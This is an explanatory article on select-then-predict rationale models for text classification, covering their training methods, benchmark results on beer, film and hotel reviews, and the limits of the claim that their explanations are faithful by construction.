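# Select-then-predict rationale models and the claim that their explanations are faithful by construction

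## What is a select-then-predict model?

A select-then-predict model is a text classifier made of two neural networks. The first receives the whole text and selects some of its words. The second receives only those words and outputs a label, such as a star rating or a topic. The selected words also serve as an explanation of the label. Someone who wonders why the model gave a review four stars can look at the words the second network received. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain et al., 2020) calls such an explanation "faithful by construction" because the second network had no access to any other text.

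Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) proposed the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, with fields like medicine in mind, where a prediction can decide a treatment and somebody has to be able to check what it is based on. The terminology is inconsistent. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) uses both "rationale extraction" and "selective rationalization" for the task, while *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) uses "select-then-predict". Lei and colleagues called the first network the generator and the second the encoder. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) then used "encoder" for the first network in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. The names *selector* for the first network and *predictor* for the second are harder to mix up.

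Lei and colleagues open with a beer review. The drinker calls the beer delicious, though perhaps not true to style, and describes "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", little carbonation, and an aroma of caramel. The drinker gave the look five stars and the smell four. The task is to predict the star rating for the look from the text and to show the words the prediction is based on. A good answer would be five stars and the phrase about the color.

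In symbols, the review is a sequence of words $x = (x_1, \dots, x_l)$, each represented by a vector of numbers. The selector $g$ goes through the review and outputs a *mask* $z = (z_1, \dots, z_l)$, a list with a 1 for every word to keep and a 0 for every word to drop. The kept words are the *rationale* and the dropped words are the *complement*. The predictor $f$ then computes

$$\hat{y} = f(z \odot x), \qquad z \sim g(x),$$

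where $\odot$ multiplies each word's vector by its mask entry. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, write the model this way, and so do Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*. In both versions a dropped word turns into a vector of zeros, so the predictor gets a sequence of the original length with blanks in it. Jain and colleagues cut the dropped words out and pass on only the extracted text. Either way, the predictor itself can be as complicated as one likes, because the restriction sits entirely on its input.

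### The 2016 model

The selector of Lei and colleagues doesn't output a single mask directly. It outputs probabilities, from which the model draws a mask. In the simpler of their two versions, independent selection, the probability of a whole mask is a product over words:

$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(z_t \mid x).$$

Two recurrent networks (networks that process a text one word at a time and carry a running summary along) go through the review from opposite ends, and their summaries at word $t$ together give the probability of keeping word $t$. Each decision therefore draws on the entire review. "Independent" only means that the decision on word 12 takes no account of what happened to word 11. Such a selector has no means of keeping a phrase as a phrase, or of passing over a word because it has already kept the same word earlier. The second version, recurrent selection, makes each choice depend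 on the previous ones,

$$p(z \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(z_t \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}),$$

by means of a small extra recurrent layer that stores the choices so far. The predictor is a recurrent network too. It runs over the rationale and turns its final state into a rating between 0 and 1, the range to which Lei and colleagues rescaled the five stars.

Both networks train together on one cost. For a review $x$ with true rating $y$ and a mask $z$, the cost is

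$$\lVert f(z \odot x) - y \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

The first term is the squared error of the prediction. It makes the selector keep words that carry information about the rating, since the predictor can't do well without them. On its own, this term wouldn't produce an explanation because, as Bastings and colleagues point out, the selector could keep the whole text, which leaves an ordinary classifier. So the second term adds a penalty of $\lambda_1$ for every kept word. The third adds a penalty of $\lambda_2$ for every switch between kept and dropped words, which favours runs of consecutive words over isolated ones.

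Lei and colleagues tried values of $\lambda_1$ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$. With $\lambda_1 = 0.0003$, selecting the six-word color phrase in the middle of the example review adds a penalty of 0.003, for six words and two switches. Selecting six words scattered through the review, no two of them adjacent, adds 0.009, for six words and twelve switches. An error of half a star is 0.1 on the rescaled range and adds 0.01 once squared. A scattered selection therefore lowers the total loss only if it removes nearly half a star of error, while the compact phrase has to remove much less.

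$\lambda_1$ sets the penalty for each selected word. Training determines what share of the text is selected, and the researcher can influence that share only by trying different values of $\lambda_1$. Later versions of the objective let the researcher specify a length. Jain and colleagues apply no penalty until the rationale exceeds a chosen share of the text, and Dai and Goebel penalise the squared difference between the rationale's length and a target length.

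The cost has no term that compares the mask with words that a person marked. The training data are reviews and ratings, the same data that an ordinary classifier would need, and the mask is a hidden intermediate variable. When a sampled mask leads to a low cost, training makes similar masks more likely; when it leads to a high cost, training makes them less likely. A review of average length has more than $10^{43}$ possible masks, so Lei and colleagues estimate the gradient of the expected cost from a few samples. Without human rationales, the selector learns what matters from the predictor, which itself learns only from what the selector lets through. Dai and Goebel describe this circular dependence as a "chicken and egg" problem. Lei and colleagues observed this process on the smell ratings, where both versions of their selector picked poor rationales in the first passes over the data and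 good ones a few passes later.

### The beer experiment

The reviews come from BeerAdvocate, a website where drinkers rate a beer's look, smell, taste and feel (or "palate") and give an overall score. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, collected 1,586,259 of them, covering 66,051 beers. SNAP, the Stanford group that hosted the data, reports on its *Web data* page that the reviews date from January 1998 to November 2011 and have a median length of 126 words. The group has since withdrawn the data at BeerAdvocate's request.

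This set appealed to rationale researchers because a small portion of it is labelled with the aspect each sentence discusses. McAuley and colleagues first paid crowd workers to label 1,000 reviews (9,245 sentences), but the workers' labels barely agreed with the researchers' own, with a kappa of 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then hired two people who could answer some simple questions about beer. Those two labelled the same reviews separately and agreed with a kappa of 0.93.

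Lei and colleagues used 994 labelled reviews as a test set and did not train on the sentence labels. They trained a separate model for each of three aspects, using roughly 80,000 to 90,000 reviews chosen so that the rating for that aspect was less correlated with the other ratings. They measured precision, the percentage of selected words that are in sentences about the target aspect.

They compared the model with two others. The first was a bigram SVM (support vector machine), a linear classifier that uses single words and word pairs. They selected the words and pairs with the highest weights. The second was a neural network with attention, which gives every word a weight and uses those weights to average its internal states. They again selected the words with the largest weights. They tuned all the methods to keep about the same share of the text.

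| Method | Appearance: precision (share kept) | Smell: precision (share kept) | Palate: precision (share kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram SVM | 38.3% (13%) | 21.6% (7%) | 24.9% (7%) |
| Attention | 80.6% (13%) | 88.4% (7%) | 65.3% (7%) |
| Independent selection | 94.8% (13%) | 93.8% (7%) | 79.3% (7%) |
| Recurrent selection | 96.3% (14%) | 95.1% (7%) | 80.2% (7%) |

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) report in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* that words picked at random reach about 18% precision for appearance, so the SVM's 38.3% is roughly twice chance and 96.3% is close to the maximum. Other groups got similar numbers from their own implementations. Bastings and colleagues obtained 94.8% for appearance with 13% of the words kept, and 98.1% with a different kind of selector. Yu and colleagues obtained 90.1% with 10% kept. The figure fell to 86.1% when they converted the ratings to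 positive-or-negative labels, which give the selector less to learn from.

These figures are impressive for a model trained without marked rationales, but they show only that the kept words come from the right part of the review, not how the predictor gets from those words to a rating. The labels are on sentences, while the model picks words. A rationale made up of "color" and "with" from the right sentence would score 100%, though neither word shows whether the drinker liked the beer. Precision also doesn't measure what the selector missed, so a single word from the right sentence scores as high as a complete phrase. The task is also fairly easy. Yu and colleagues observe that one sentence often covers an aspect and contains a clear opinion about it, so a selector can find the sentence from its topic alone.

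### Conditions on a rationale

Yu and colleagues state the conditions a rationale should satisfy, and later work has largely kept their terms. Here $X$ is the text, $Y$ is the label, $R$ is the rationale and $R^c$ is its complement.

*Sufficiency* means that the rationale alone predicts the label as well as the full text does:

$$p(Y \mid R) = p(Y \mid X).$$

*Comprehensiveness* means that the complement holds little information about the label. With $H$ for entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the label once one knows the words in question, the condition is

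$$H(Y \mid R^c) \ge H(Y \mid R) + h$$

for some margin $h$. A reader of the leftovers should be clearly less sure of the label than a reader of the rationale. *Compactness* puts an upper limit on the number of kept words and another on the number of switches, so it is the pair of penalties from 2016 in the form of hard bounds.

A rationale can be sufficient without being comprehensive. Suppose a review praises the color in one sentence and the foam in another. The color phrase may be sufficient to predict five stars, but the sentence about the foam remains in the complement and predicts the rating just as well. The 2016 cost function encourages sufficiency through its error term and compactness through its penalties, but it has no term for the complement. Yu and colleagues proposed comprehensiveness to fill that gap.

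The 2016 paper provides some direct evidence on sufficiency. On the beer ratings, the joint model's error was close to that of the best network with the full text, even when the selector kept few words. Lei and colleagues also tried the method on AskUbuntu, a forum for technical questions, where the task was to find earlier questions similar to a new one. They scored the rankings by mean average precision, which is higher when the truly similar questions come near the top. The full body of a question gave 53.0, a rationale of about 12% of the text gave 54.6, and the question's title, which its author wrote as a summary, gave 60.0. The rationale did slightly better than the full body, presumably because much of a typical forum question is irrelevant.

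DeYoung and colleagues turned the two conditions into scores for a single trained model. For comprehensiveness, they delete the rationale and measure how far the model's probability for its original answer drops; a large drop is good. For sufficiency, they keep only the rationale and measure the drop in the same probability, which should be small.

Neither condition requires that a person find the rationale convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier papers often conflated. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation. If the explanation reads well but has little connection to the model's computation, the judge is arguably worse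 off than with no explanation, because the judge will take it for the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings nor human-marked evidence can test faithfulness, because people don't know how the model works (if they did, they wouldn't need the explanation) and their markings reflect how they think the task should be done. By that standard, the 96.3% on beer reviews measures plausibility.

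The argument for faithfulness rests on the architecture of a select-then-predict model, in which the content of a dropped word never enters the predictor. *Post-hoc explanation*, by contrast, takes a model that was trained without a selection step and tries to identify afterwards which words mattered. LIME, a widely used method, runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the outputs. Gradient methods compute how small changes to each word's vector would shift the output. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, built a post-hoc counterpart to the 2016 model from the same kinds of network. They trained a predictor on full texts, froze it, and then trained selectors to find the words that raised its score for a given label. The selected words are an estimate of what mattered to a network that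 had access to the full text.

By 2020, researchers already disagreed about how much that difference shows about faithfulness. DeYoung and colleagues computed their two faithfulness scores only for methods that give words graded importance. They exempted select-then-predict models as "inherently faithful", adding in a footnote that this assumes independent networks. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any model claimed to be inherently interpretable should face the same tests as a post-hoc method. They point out that researchers had also called attention inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on that claim.

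## How can a selector be trained when its choices are discrete?

The argument for faithfulness requires that the predictor receive nothing from dropped words, because a word passed on at even a tenth of its strength could still influence the label. So the mask must contain only zeros and ones, which makes the selector hard to train.

Backpropagation computes how much a small change in each of a neural network's weights would change the loss, and training then moves each weight in the direction that lowers it. Suppose the selector gives a word a score of 0.62 and keeps every word that scores above 0.5. A small change in one of the selector's weights might raise the score to 0.63, but the mask, the prediction and the loss would stay the same. The derivative is therefore zero, and the weight doesn't change, however bad the selection is. At exactly 0.5 the mask jumps and there is no derivative.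 Drawing the mask at random doesn't help, because it also uses a threshold. The program picks a random number between 0 and 1 and keeps the word if that number is below the word's keep probability.

Unlike the selector, the predictor can be trained by ordinary backpropagation, because its output for any given mask changes smoothly with its own weights. Lei and colleagues trained it this way on the sampled rationales.

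### Learning from sampled masks

The cost of one mask doesn't change smoothly with the selector's weights, but the average cost over all possible masks does, because the weights determine how probable each mask is. Write $\phi$ for the selector's weights and $C(z)$ for the cost of mask $z$, penalties included. Then

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[C(z)] = \sum_z C(z)\, \nabla_\phi\, p(z \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, C(z)\, \nabla_\phi \log p(z \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[C(z)\, \nabla_\phi \log p(z \mid x)\big].$$

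The middle step uses the rule that the derivative of $\log p$ is the derivative of $p$ divided by $p$. The last expression is an average over masks that the selector draws, so a few samples can estimate the sum over every possible mask. It doesn't require a derivative of the cost with respect to the mask. Statisticians call $\nabla_\phi \log p$ the score, which gives the *score-function gradient* its name. Machine-learning papers usually call the method REINFORCE, after Ronald Williams's 1992 work on reinforcement learning.

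For example, suppose the selector keeps a word with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the word's log-odds of being in the rationale and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Let $p = 0.5$, and let the loss be 0.3 with the word and 0.9 without it. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is $1 - p = 0.5$ for keeping the word and $-p = -0.5$ for dropping it. A draw that keeps the word therefore gives a gradient estimate of $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$, and a draw that drops it gives $0.9 \times (-0.5) = -0.45$. Both draws are equally likely, so the mean is $-0.15$, which is the true gradient of the expected loss. Training moves $\theta$ against the gradient, so on average it raises the probability of keeping the word, which lowers the expected loss.

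But half of the individual steps go in the wrong direction. Whenever the selector keeps the word, the estimated gradient is positive, so the update makes keeping it less likely, even though keeping it was the better choice. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average, but it has high *variance*, meaning single estimates scatter widely around the average. Their standard deviation here is 0.3, twice the size of the true gradient.

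The usual remedy is to subtract a number, called a *baseline*, from the cost before multiplying by the score. With a baseline of 0.6, the average of the two costs, keeping the word gives $(0.3 - 0.6) \times 0.5 = -0.15$ and dropping it gives $(0.9 - 0.6) \times (-0.5) = -0.15$. Both draws now give the true gradient. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the mean of the estimate. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the score averages to zero, and so does any constant times the score.

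With a whole review, no constant baseline can remove the variance. Beer reviews average about 145 words, and the model computes one cost for the entire mask, then applies it to every word's decision. Suppose the choices about all the other words add either 0 or 0.8 to the cost, with equal probability. The average cost is now 1.0, and with that as the baseline, the sampled gradients for our word are $-0.35$ and $+0.05$, each half the time. The mean is still $-0.15$, but half of the updates again go in the wrong direction because of the choices about unrelated words.

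In *SPECTRA*, Guerreiro and Martins (2021) tested a baseline equal to the moving average of recent losses. With it, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) rose from 0.76 to 0.78 on sentences from film reviews, but fell from 0.84 to 0.82 on longer film reviews and from 0.66 to 0.56 on hotel reviews. REAL-X, a later model designed to stop the choice of words from encoding the label, uses an estimator called REBAR, which builds a better baseline from the kind of soft mask described next.

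### Soft masks and the temperature

The score-function method treats the predictor as a black box that returns one number. But the predictor is a neural network, so if the mask could vary smoothly, backpropagation could compute a separate slope for each mask entry. *Reparameterization* allows this by moving the randomness into a noise source that is independent of the selector's weights, and making the mask a smooth function of the weights and the noise.

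For discrete choices the standard version is the Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole described in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016). For one word, the program draws two random numbers $G_0$ and $G_1$ from a Gumbel distribution (each is $-\log(-\log u)$ for a uniform random $u$ between 0 and 1) and computes

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta + G_1 - G_0}{\tau}\right).$$

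Keeping the word whenever $\theta + G_1 - G_0$ is positive would keep it with probability exactly $\sigma(\theta)$, so this rule samples the mask correctly. The formula replaces that hard rule with a gradual one, and the *temperature* $\tau$ sets how gradual it is. When the numerator is 1, the mask entry is 0.55 at a temperature of 5, 0.73 at 1, and 0.99995 at 0.1.

A soft mask has a gradient, but it is the gradient of a different problem. As *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020) puts it precisely, the estimate is unbiased for the average cost of soft masks and biased for the average cost of hard ones. The word from the earlier example makes the size of the bias visible, if one assumes that the cost falls along a straight line from 0.9 to 0.3 as the mask entry goes from 0 to 1:

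| Estimate of the gradient (true value −0.15) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Score function, no baseline | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| Score function, baseline 0.6 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 1 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| Gumbel-softmax, temperature 0.1 | −0.149 | 0.36 |

At a temperature of 1, the estimate is a third too small, but it varies very little between draws, and no draw gives a gradient with the wrong sign. At 0.1, the bias nearly vanishes, but the estimate varies more than the plain score-function estimate does. This is because the curve is almost a step at a low temperature, so most draws land on the flat parts and give a gradient near zero, while the few that land on the steep part give a very large one. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) describes the temperature as a way to trade bias against variance. A common compromise is to start at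 a high temperature and lower it during training. Jang and colleagues did this, stopping at a small value above zero.

Soft masks also cause a mismatch between training and use. During training the predictor gets every word at some fraction of its strength, so it can learn to use faint traces of words that a hard mask removes at test time. The *straight-through* form avoids this by rounding the soft mask to zeros and ones before it reaches the predictor, so the predictor trains on real rationales. Backpropagation then uses the slope of the soft mask, as if the rounding had not happened. Because this gradient belongs to a computation the model didn't perform, the estimate is still biased. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), a recent attempt at better estimators, reports the same trade-off for the straight-through form: a smaller temperature lowers the bias and raises the variance. According to Dai and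 Goebel, Gumbel-softmax has nonetheless become a standard component of rationale models.

### The stretched variable of Bastings and colleagues

Bastings and colleagues wanted an unbiased gradient and a mask that reaches exactly 0 and exactly 1. Their solution is a random variable that they call HardKuma, after the Kumaraswamy distribution, a family of curves on the interval between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, $a$ and $b$. The selector predicts an $a$ and a $b$ for each word, and the program then draws the mask entry in three steps. It turns a uniform random number $u$ into a Kumaraswamy sample, stretches that sample to an interval slightly wider than 0 to 1, and clips whatever sticks out:

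$$k = \big(1 - (1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a}, \qquad t = l + (r - l)\,k, \qquad h = \min(1, \max(0, t)).$$

Bastings and colleagues illustrate the idea with $a = b = 0.5$ and an interval from $l = -0.1$ to $r = 1.1$. If $u = 0.1$, then $k$ is 0.036 and $t$ is $-0.06$, so the mask entry is exactly 0. If $u = 0.9$, then $t$ is 1.08 and the entry is exactly 1. If $u = 0.5$, the entry is 0.575. With these values, about 16% of draws give exactly 0, about 21% give exactly 1, and the rest fall in between. The selector can move more of the probability to either end by changing $a$ and $b$.

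The slope of the clipping function is undefined at two points, but a random draw lands on them with probability zero, so the gradient estimate is unbiased for a model whose masks may contain fractions, though not for the strictly binary model of 2016. A clipped draw has a slope of zero, so the prediction error provides a gradient for a word only when that word's draw lands between 0 and 1. If the selector assigned 0 or 1 to every word with certainty, this training signal would disappear.

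The formula also gives the probability that a word's entry is exactly 0, which makes the expected length of the rationale a smooth function of the weights:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{length}] = \sum_i \big(1 - P(h_i = 0)\big).$$

This term can be computed without sampling. Bastings and colleagues use it to target a particular length. They make the per-word penalty weight $\lambda$ trainable instead of fixed, so that it rises while the expected length is above the target and falls while the length is below it. This method is called Lagrangian relaxation. They compute the expected number of switches between kept and dropped words in the same way, so they can also penalise scattered selections. When they tried the adjustable penalty with the binary selector of Lei and colleagues, training became unstable and sometimes ended with every word selected.

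At test time, the model sets each word's mask entry without random sampling. It compares the probabilities that the entry is exactly 0, exactly 1 or in between, and takes the most likely of the three. If "in between" is most likely, the entry is the expected value of the underlying Kumaraswamy variable, so the mask can still contain a word at, say, 40% strength. Bastings and colleagues count every word with a non-zero entry as selected. This is a fair way to count, but the displayed rationale doesn't show that some words reached the predictor weaker than others.

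On the beer reviews, HardKuma improved precision most on palate, the hardest of the three aspects in the 2016 experiment. It reached 89.8%, against 80.5% for the HardKuma paper's own version of the binary selector, when both selected 7% of the text. A second experiment used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews in five classes from very negative to very positive. With about 40% of the words, HardKuma classified 45.8% of the test sentences correctly and the binary selector 42.2%, while a network given the full text reached 47.4%.

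### Selection without sampling

Guerreiro and Martins removed the randomness altogether. In their method, SPECTRA, the selector gives each word a score $s_i$, and an optimisation routine inside the network finds the mask that solves

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_{z \in [0,1]^L} \; \sum_i s_i z_i + \sum_i r_i\, z_i z_{i+1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i z_i \le B.$$

The first sum rewards keeping words with high scores. The second gives a bonus $r_i$ for keeping two adjacent words, which favours phrases. The budget $B$ is a hard upper limit on length. The squared term at the end makes training possible. Without it, the best mask would contain only zeros and ones and would change abruptly whenever one word's score overtook another's, so the gradient would again be zero almost everywhere.

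If two words have scores of 0.8 and 0.6, with a budget of one word and no bonus for neighbours, the solution is a mask of 0.6 and 0.4. Raising the first score slightly raises the first entry and lowers the second, so the mask has a usable gradient. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.1 turns them into 8 and 6, and the solution becomes exactly 1 and 0. Guerreiro and Martins used temperatures between 0.05 and 0.2 in training, so that some entries were fractions and gradients could reach the selector. At test time they used 0.001, which makes the mask practically binary.

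Since nothing is random, the gradient is exact and has no sampling variance. However, it is the gradient for soft masks, and the change of temperature means that the predictor is tested on sharper masks than it trained on. The optimisation is also slow. It goes through the text word by word, tracking how much of the budget it has used, and on long film reviews an epoch (one pass over the training data) took 600 seconds, compared with 120 for HardKuma or the score function.

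Guerreiro and Martins ran each of these methods five times with different random starting points, or *seeds*. The table gives the mean F1 score, with the worst and best runs in brackets. For the first three methods, they fixed the rationale's length at test time by taking the highest-scoring words, because those selectors tended to end up keeping every word or none.

| Method | Film-review sentences | Hotel reviews |
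|---|---|---|
| Score function | 0.76 (0.71–0.80) | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) |
| Score function with baseline | 0.78 (0.76–0.80) | 0.56 (0.34–0.64) |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.70 (0.67–0.72) | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) |
| HardKuma | 0.80 (0.80–0.81) | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) |
| SPECTRA | 0.80 (0.79–0.81) | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) |
| Full text, no selection | 0.83 (0.82–0.83) | 0.87 (0.86–0.88) |

The hotel test set has only 200 reviews, so small differences in that column mean little, but the baseline's scores there varied widely between runs. With the same code and data, one run reached 0.64 and another 0.34.

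HardKuma looks as steady as SPECTRA here, but its rationales were less stable. On beer reviews, Guerreiro and Martins also measured how well the selected words matched the sentences that people had marked. SPECTRA scored between 0.56 and 0.68 over its five runs, while HardKuma's scores ranged from 0.00, in runs where it kept no words, to 0.90. HardKuma's worst run still had a squared error of 0.020, close to the 0.019 average of a network given the full text, so anyone who monitored only the predictions could have missed that the rationales were empty.

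### Training the parts separately

Jain and colleagues avoided the gradient problem by not training the selector and the predictor together. Their method, FRESH, has three stages.

The first stage trains an ordinary classifier, which Jain and colleagues call the support model, on the full texts. This model is used only to score the importance of each word. They tried scoring words by the attention on each word in the classifier's second-to-last layer and by the gradient of its output with respect to each word. The second stage turns the scores into binary labels by marking either the $k$ highest-scoring words or the span of $k$ consecutive words with the highest total score. One can then train an extractor, a network that labels each word as kept or dropped, to reproduce those labels, or simply use the marked words directly. The third stage trains a new predictor from scratch on the extracted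 snippets, using the class labels of the original texts.

Each stage is ordinary supervised learning, so no gradient has to pass through the mask. The predictor also receives the same kind of input in training and in use, snippets containing a fixed share of the text. The faithfulness claim concerns this new predictor, which receives only the snippet, so it doesn't depend on whether the importance scores describe the support model accurately.

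Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with joint training on five datasets: film-review sentences labelled positive or negative; news articles on four topics (AGNews); abstracts of clinical trials, where the task is to infer how a treatment affected an outcome (Evidence Inference); full film reviews (Movies); and passages with a question and a proposed answer that is true or false (MultiRC). All the models were built on BERT, a language model pre-trained on a large amount of text. Every method selects the words it scores highest. The results below are again F1, with the worst and best of five seeds in brackets.

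| Dataset (share kept) | Full text | Joint training, score function | FRESH, attention | FRESH, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (20%) | 0.90 | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.68 (0.67–0.70) |
| AGNews (20%) | 0.94 | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.86 (0.85–0.86) |
| Evidence Inference (10%) | 0.73 | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) | 0.62 (0.61–0.64) |
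| Movies (30%) | 0.95 | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |
| MultiRC (20%) | 0.68 | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) | 0.66 (0.65–0.67) |

FRESH's main advantage is reliability. On the film-review sentences, the best jointly trained run scored 0.84 and the best FRESH run 0.82, but the worst jointly trained run scored 0.47, about what guessing would give on two equally common labels. The jointly trained runs also came after a search over 20 settings of the length and continuity penalties, which FRESH does not have. Many of those settings led to a selector that kept the whole document or none of it.

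HardKuma did much worse in this comparison, scoring only 0.59 on the film-review sentences and as low as 0.19 in individual runs on AGNews. This is probably due more to the set-up than to the method. Jain and colleagues used the settings from the original code without searching for better ones, and they forced the rationale to a fixed length at test time. Guerreiro and Martins tuned HardKuma carefully, used its own test-time rule, and got 0.80 on the same sentences. They found that rule critical, but they also used smaller recurrent networks in place of BERT. Jain and colleagues suspected that replacing dropped words with zeros may work badly with BERT, particularly when training adjusts only its top layers, as it did in their experiments.

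The drawback of this simplicity is that the selector in FRESH gets no feedback from the predictor, so nothing corrects it when it picks words that mattered to a classifier with the full text but make little sense alone. In "not a good film", for instance, the support model might give "good" the highest score, and a snippet without "not" would mislead the predictor. The choice of importance score also matters a good deal, and neither kind is better on every dataset. Attention was 13 points better than gradients on the film-review sentences and 3 points worse on MultiRC. Training a separate extractor on the binary labels, which might have corrected some of these errors, brought no improvement over using the scores directly.

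However, separate training prevents one failure of joint training, in which the predictor adapts to a poor selector and each then keeps the other from improving.

### Copying a teacher's rationales

In January 2026 Dai and Goebel combined joint training with supervised labels for the selector, focusing on small models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained select-then-predict models that keep about 15% of the image patches. With a large network, accuracy dropped from 98.4% on the full image to 96.4% on the selected patches. With the smallest network, it dropped from 96.8% to 79.7%. They attribute the larger drop to the circular dependence between selector and predictor, which does more harm when both networks are weak.

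Their method, REKD, uses *knowledge distillation*, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". The teacher is itself a select-then-predict model that Dai and Goebel trained jointly. The student trains on a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{own}} + (1 - \alpha)\big(\lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}} + \tau^2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}\big).$$

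$\mathcal{L}_{\text{own}}$ is the student's ordinary joint loss, which penalizes prediction error and rationale length. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$ measures, word by word, how far the student's soft mask is from the teacher's, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ measures how far the student's predicted labels are from the teacher's. Dai and Goebel set $\lambda_R$ to 0.5 and $\alpha$ to 0.3, which puts most of the weight on imitating the teacher.

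The student's selector uses the straight-through Gumbel-softmax, with a temperature that falls from 5 to 0.1 during training and also applies to the distillation terms. Early in training, the student therefore matches a smoothed version of the teacher's selection probabilities, with most words near the middle of the range. By the end, it matches nearly binary choices.

Dai and Goebel tested REKD on IMDB film reviews, where the models keep about 10% of the text, and on two image datasets, where they keep about 15% of the patches. The accuracies are averages over ten seeds.

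| Student | Full input | Joint training alone | REKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT Small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| IMDB, BERT Mini | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT Small | 98.1% | 88.9% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT Tiny | 96.8% | 79.7% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT Small | 94.4% | 77.9% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT Tiny | 90.3% | 64.5% | 77.7% |

ViT, or vision transformer, is the image counterpart of BERT. The CIFAR-100 experiments used the dataset's 20 broad classes. The runs also became more consistent. For the smallest network on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation fell from 5.4 points to 0.3.

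The gains on text are modest, because joint training already worked well there. Dai and Goebel note that the IMDB students, which see only a tenth of the text, beat the same networks given all of it, and suggest that the teacher's rationales contain patterns that the small classifiers missed. That may be so, but the full-text classifiers had no teacher, and a fairer comparison would distil a full-text teacher into them as well.

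In further tests on CIFAR-10, copying only the teacher's rationales gave 96.7% accuracy for the larger student and 93.0% for the smaller one, almost the full benefit of having a teacher. Copying only the teacher's predicted labels gave 70.2% and 65.0%, well below joint training with no teacher. When the teacher was another copy of the student, accuracy rose by about two points, so some of the benefit comes from a steadier training signal, but most comes from the quality of the teacher's selections.

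Dai and Goebel also set $\alpha$ to zero, which removes the student's own loss and leaves pure imitation. They note that this is close to what FRESH does. Pure imitation scored 96.7% and 92.8%, within a point of the complete method, so the student's own exploration adds only a little. Giving the selector explicit labels for which parts to keep helps most. This is also the idea behind FRESH, but here the labels come from a trained rationale model instead of attention or gradients. Someone still has to train that model jointly, and it needs to be good. All the students in a task copied a single teacher, and on both image sets that teacher came from a seed that had scored above the average for its size.

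## What does "faithful by construction" guarantee?

The argument that a select-then-predict model is faithful by construction has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The predictor computes the label from the kept words and has no other input.
2. Information that never enters a computation cannot change its result.
3. Therefore the dropped words cannot affect the label, except by affecting which words the selector keeps.

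The exception in the conclusion is easy to overlook. Write $g(x)$ for the mask that the selector produces at test time. The whole model then computes

$$\hat{y} = f\big(g(x) \odot x\big),$$

and the text $x$ appears in this formula twice. The mask blanks out the dropped words in the second $x$, which goes to the predictor. The first $x$ is the selector's input, and it is still the complete text. So the guarantee is conditional. If somebody changes a dropped word and the selector still keeps the same words, the label stays the same. If the selector now keeps different words, the label can change too.

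Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, illustrate this with an imaginary model that scores film reviews from 0 to 1. If a review contains "very good", the selector keeps only "very" and the predictor outputs 1. If it contains "not good", the selector keeps only "not" and the predictor outputs 0.1. If "good" appears without either word before it, the selector keeps "good" and the predictor outputs 0.8. For any other review, the selector keeps nothing and the predictor outputs 0.5. The review "The movie was very good" therefore has the rationale "very" and scores 1. Replacing "good" with "long" leaves an empty rationale and a score of 0.5. The guarantee holds because the predictor never received the word "good", yet replacing that word halved the score. Camburu and colleagues call such an arrangement between selector and predictor a *handshake*.

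Jain and colleagues claim only that FRESH's explanations are faithful to the predictor, so the user still gets no explanation of why the selector kept the words it did.

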